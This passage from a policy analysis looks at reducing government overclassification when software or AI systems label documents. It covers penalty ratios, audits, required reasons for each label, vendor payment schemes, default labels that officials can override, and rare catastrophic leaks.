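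Most of the reduction in the penalty here comes from ranking the documents. With these ratios and no ceiling, the best choice would be to label the maintenance documents too, but that would lower the penalty by only another 25. An agency that would never rank its secrets voluntarily might do so if it had to fit them under a ceiling.

Agencies often set a floor on recall, and they should also set a ceiling on the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, the system catches 325 of the 415 secrets, or 78%. It would need about 1,970 labels to reach 90%, so this classifier can't satisfy both a 90% floor and a ceiling of 1,000. The agency could buy a better classifier or have people read the middle group. If those reviewers made no mistakes, they would restrict only the 75 real secrets there, bringing the total to 575 labels and recall to 90%. If they also wrongly restricted 30% of the harmless documents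 in that group, the total would be about 1,003, just over the ceiling, so the ceiling would put some pressure on cautious reviewers too.

A fixed ceiling on the number of labels is too rigid for permanent use, because an archive might really contain 1,200 secrets. A better rule would limit the share of harmless documents that the system restricts, as estimated by random audit. In the example, that share is 17% without the ceiling and 7% with it.

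### A reason for each label

The 2009 order requires an official making an original classification decision to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, but she doesn't have to write it down. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Reducing Overclassification* report by Goitein and Shapiro proposes a short electronic form on which she would describe the damage, explain her choice of level and certify that she has no significant doubt. In an emergency she could classify first and finish the form within ten days. If she didn't finish it, the document would lose its classification.

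President Clinton tried a weaker version in a 1995 order that required a concise reason for each original classification decision. Officials could comply by citing a category, such as "1.4(b)" in today's order, which covers foreign government information. Two years later, a government commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found that the requirement did little to stop officials from classifying by rote.

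In a 2011 response to Goitein and Shapiro's report, Aftergood doubted that a longer explanation would do much better. He argued that few officials knowingly abuse classification and that those who have to justify a decision will find a way to do so. He preferred to have a wide range of people review the decisions. Goitein and Shapiro's answer to boilerplate is to have auditors read the forms and count vague reasons against the official, so the form is probably worth little without the audits.

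A form that asks for a reason is supposed to take an official some effort, so that she gives up if her only thought was "why not?" But a language model can write a plausible reason for any label in seconds, so its reason is useful only if a person can check it. The software should therefore identify the passage that justifies the label, the relevant paragraph of the classification guide, the expected harm and the date the label ends. An auditor could then delete the passage and run the software again. If the label stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't determine it.

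Recording the guide paragraph also lets the agency find every document that relied on it if the agency later drops that paragraph. Goitein and Shapiro make this point about officials.

### Penalties, awards and payment

Goitein and Shapiro would have each agency's inspector general read 20 to 30 randomly chosen documents from each audited official. Officials who were wrong more than 25% of the time would face another audit six months later. Continued failures would lead to retraining, then a note in their file, then suspension, and then loss of the authority to classify. Their managers could lose bonuses. The second audit matters because the samples are small. An official who is wrong 15% of the time has about a 7% chance of failing an audit of 25 documents through bad luck.

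The 25% limit may suit officials, who have to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt, but it can't be used for software with a high cost ratio. At 49 to 1, 81% of the labels in the example are wrong even when the system works perfectly, including 40% of those in the top group. The limit for software has to be based on the declared ratio and the quality of the classifier.

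Harper proposes fining senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and paying staff who successfully challenge a label in good faith. There is some reason to think the additional challenges would succeed, since in fiscal 2015 agencies overturned all or part of the classification in 411 of the 814 challenges they decided (*Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy*). The success rate would presumably fall as people brought weaker cases, and two colleagues could cheat by having one over-label documents for the other to challenge. Keeping the awards small and choosing the eligible documents at random would limit both problems.

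Nobody can fairly fine an agency for habitual overclassification without measuring it, and the government no longer publishes a count of classification decisions. Harper therefore also wants standard definitions and public annual audits. A report on an AI labeler should give the over-labeling and under-labeling rates for each level. A single rate would count a document wrongly labeled Top Secret the same whether it should be Secret or public, and it could hide bad results at one level behind good results at another.

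Another approach is to make officials less afraid of failing to mark a secret. Hathaway would narrow the Espionage Act, the main law against disclosing defense secrets, and let people accused of revealing classified information defend themselves by showing that it posed no real threat or that the public interest justified disclosure. These changes might protect reporters and whistleblowers, but they would affect labeling only indirectly, because they concern leaks. Goitein and Shapiro's "hold harmless" rule would address labeling more directly by protecting derivative classifiers who leave something unmarked because the original guidance was ambiguous.

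A company that sells labeling software needs similar protection. If a contract penalizes only missed secrets, the company is safest selling software that labels everything. If the agency instead deducts $1 from the fee for each over-label and $49 for each miss, the company earns the most by labeling the same 2,000 documents that it is best for the agency to have labeled. The agency should expect about 40 misses at that setting and shouldn't treat them as a breach of contract.

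The deductions have to be based on random audits, because complaints would again reveal mostly misses. But audits find few misses, so the payment would depend partly on chance. If reviewers read 200 of the 8,000 open documents, each secret they found would count as 40 and cost the company $1,960. To reduce the role of chance, the agency could combine several audits or test the software on documents whose sensitivity experts have already agreed on.

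### A default that officials can override

Souza and colleagues, who tested software on the State Department cables, propose a system that predicts the right label for each new message and applies it unless the sender manually raises or lowers it. The system would also show which officials tend to depart from the norm on similar subjects. The researchers argue that it could correct itself and become more accurate as people found and fixed the sources of error.

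Software that sets a default label based on what an official has written could reduce over-labeling caused by haste. Some classified systems already have default levels, but these don't depend on the text. If the software set a routine travel message to unclassified, a busy official would have to make an effort to restrict it. The default would also give her some protection if she left it unchanged, because she could say she had followed the system's recommendation.

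The software's default also protects officials who leave a label too high. If the default is Secret, an official who lowers it takes personal responsibility for any harm, while one who accepts it takes none. Suppose the software sets 2,000 of 10,000 documents to restricted, 1,625 of them wrongly. If officials lower 5% of the wrongly restricted documents and needlessly raise 2% of the 7,960 harmless documents that start as unclassified, they remove about 81 over-labels and add about 159. If the developer then retrains the software on their choices, it becomes more cautious. Retraining corrects the software only if officials' overrides are more accurate than its predictions.

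Comparing officials with their colleagues has the same weakness. Hathaway would notify officials who classify more than their peers to encourage them to classify less, just as some households use less energy after learning that others do. But if the whole office overclassifies, the average is a bad target, and the version by Souza and colleagues would flag the one careful official for departing from it.

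An agency could make the default less risky by starting the middle 1,500 documents as unclassified and asking for a reason only when the author raises the label. At a 49-to-1 penalty ratio, this would be worthwhile if authors caught at least 49 of the 75 secrets and needlessly restricted no more than 10% of the harmless documents. Authors know their documents well, so that may be realistic, but nobody appears to have tested it. A trial could give some authors this default, others a restricted default and others none, and have independent reviewers judge the results.

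### When one leak could outweigh everything

Any labeling threshold implies a relative weight for over-labeling and under-labeling, even though, as Schwellenbach notes, intelligence officials would object that nobody can put a price on national security. The State Department's cutoffs, for example, implied a ratio of roughly 10 to 1.

The harm from over-labeling is hard to quantify. Lin argues that the charge for it can be somewhat arbitrary, like a fine, as long as it is large enough to matter and small enough not to dominate an agency's budget. That seems reasonable, since every penalty ratio between 19 and 199 gives the same labels in the main example, so a rough estimate is enough to rule out restricting everything. Setting the penalty to zero is also a judgment about the harm, because it assumes there is none.

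The objection about a single disastrous leak is harder to answer because an average ratio can obscure the harm from such a leak. Suppose one would be as bad as 100,000 over-labels. In the example, restricting the bottom 8,000 documents does more harm than leaving them open, by the equivalent of 6,000 over-labels. The possibility of a disaster would justify restricting them only if the chance that the group contains such a secret were above 6%. An agency can investigate whether it is by asking which documents could contain the secret and having people read those first.

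For a few subjects, such as the design of nuclear weapons, perhaps almost any document could matter. Those subjects should have their own penalty ratio and no ceiling on labels. The agency would then have to list them and justify including any that seem routine, such as an embassy's hotel bookings.
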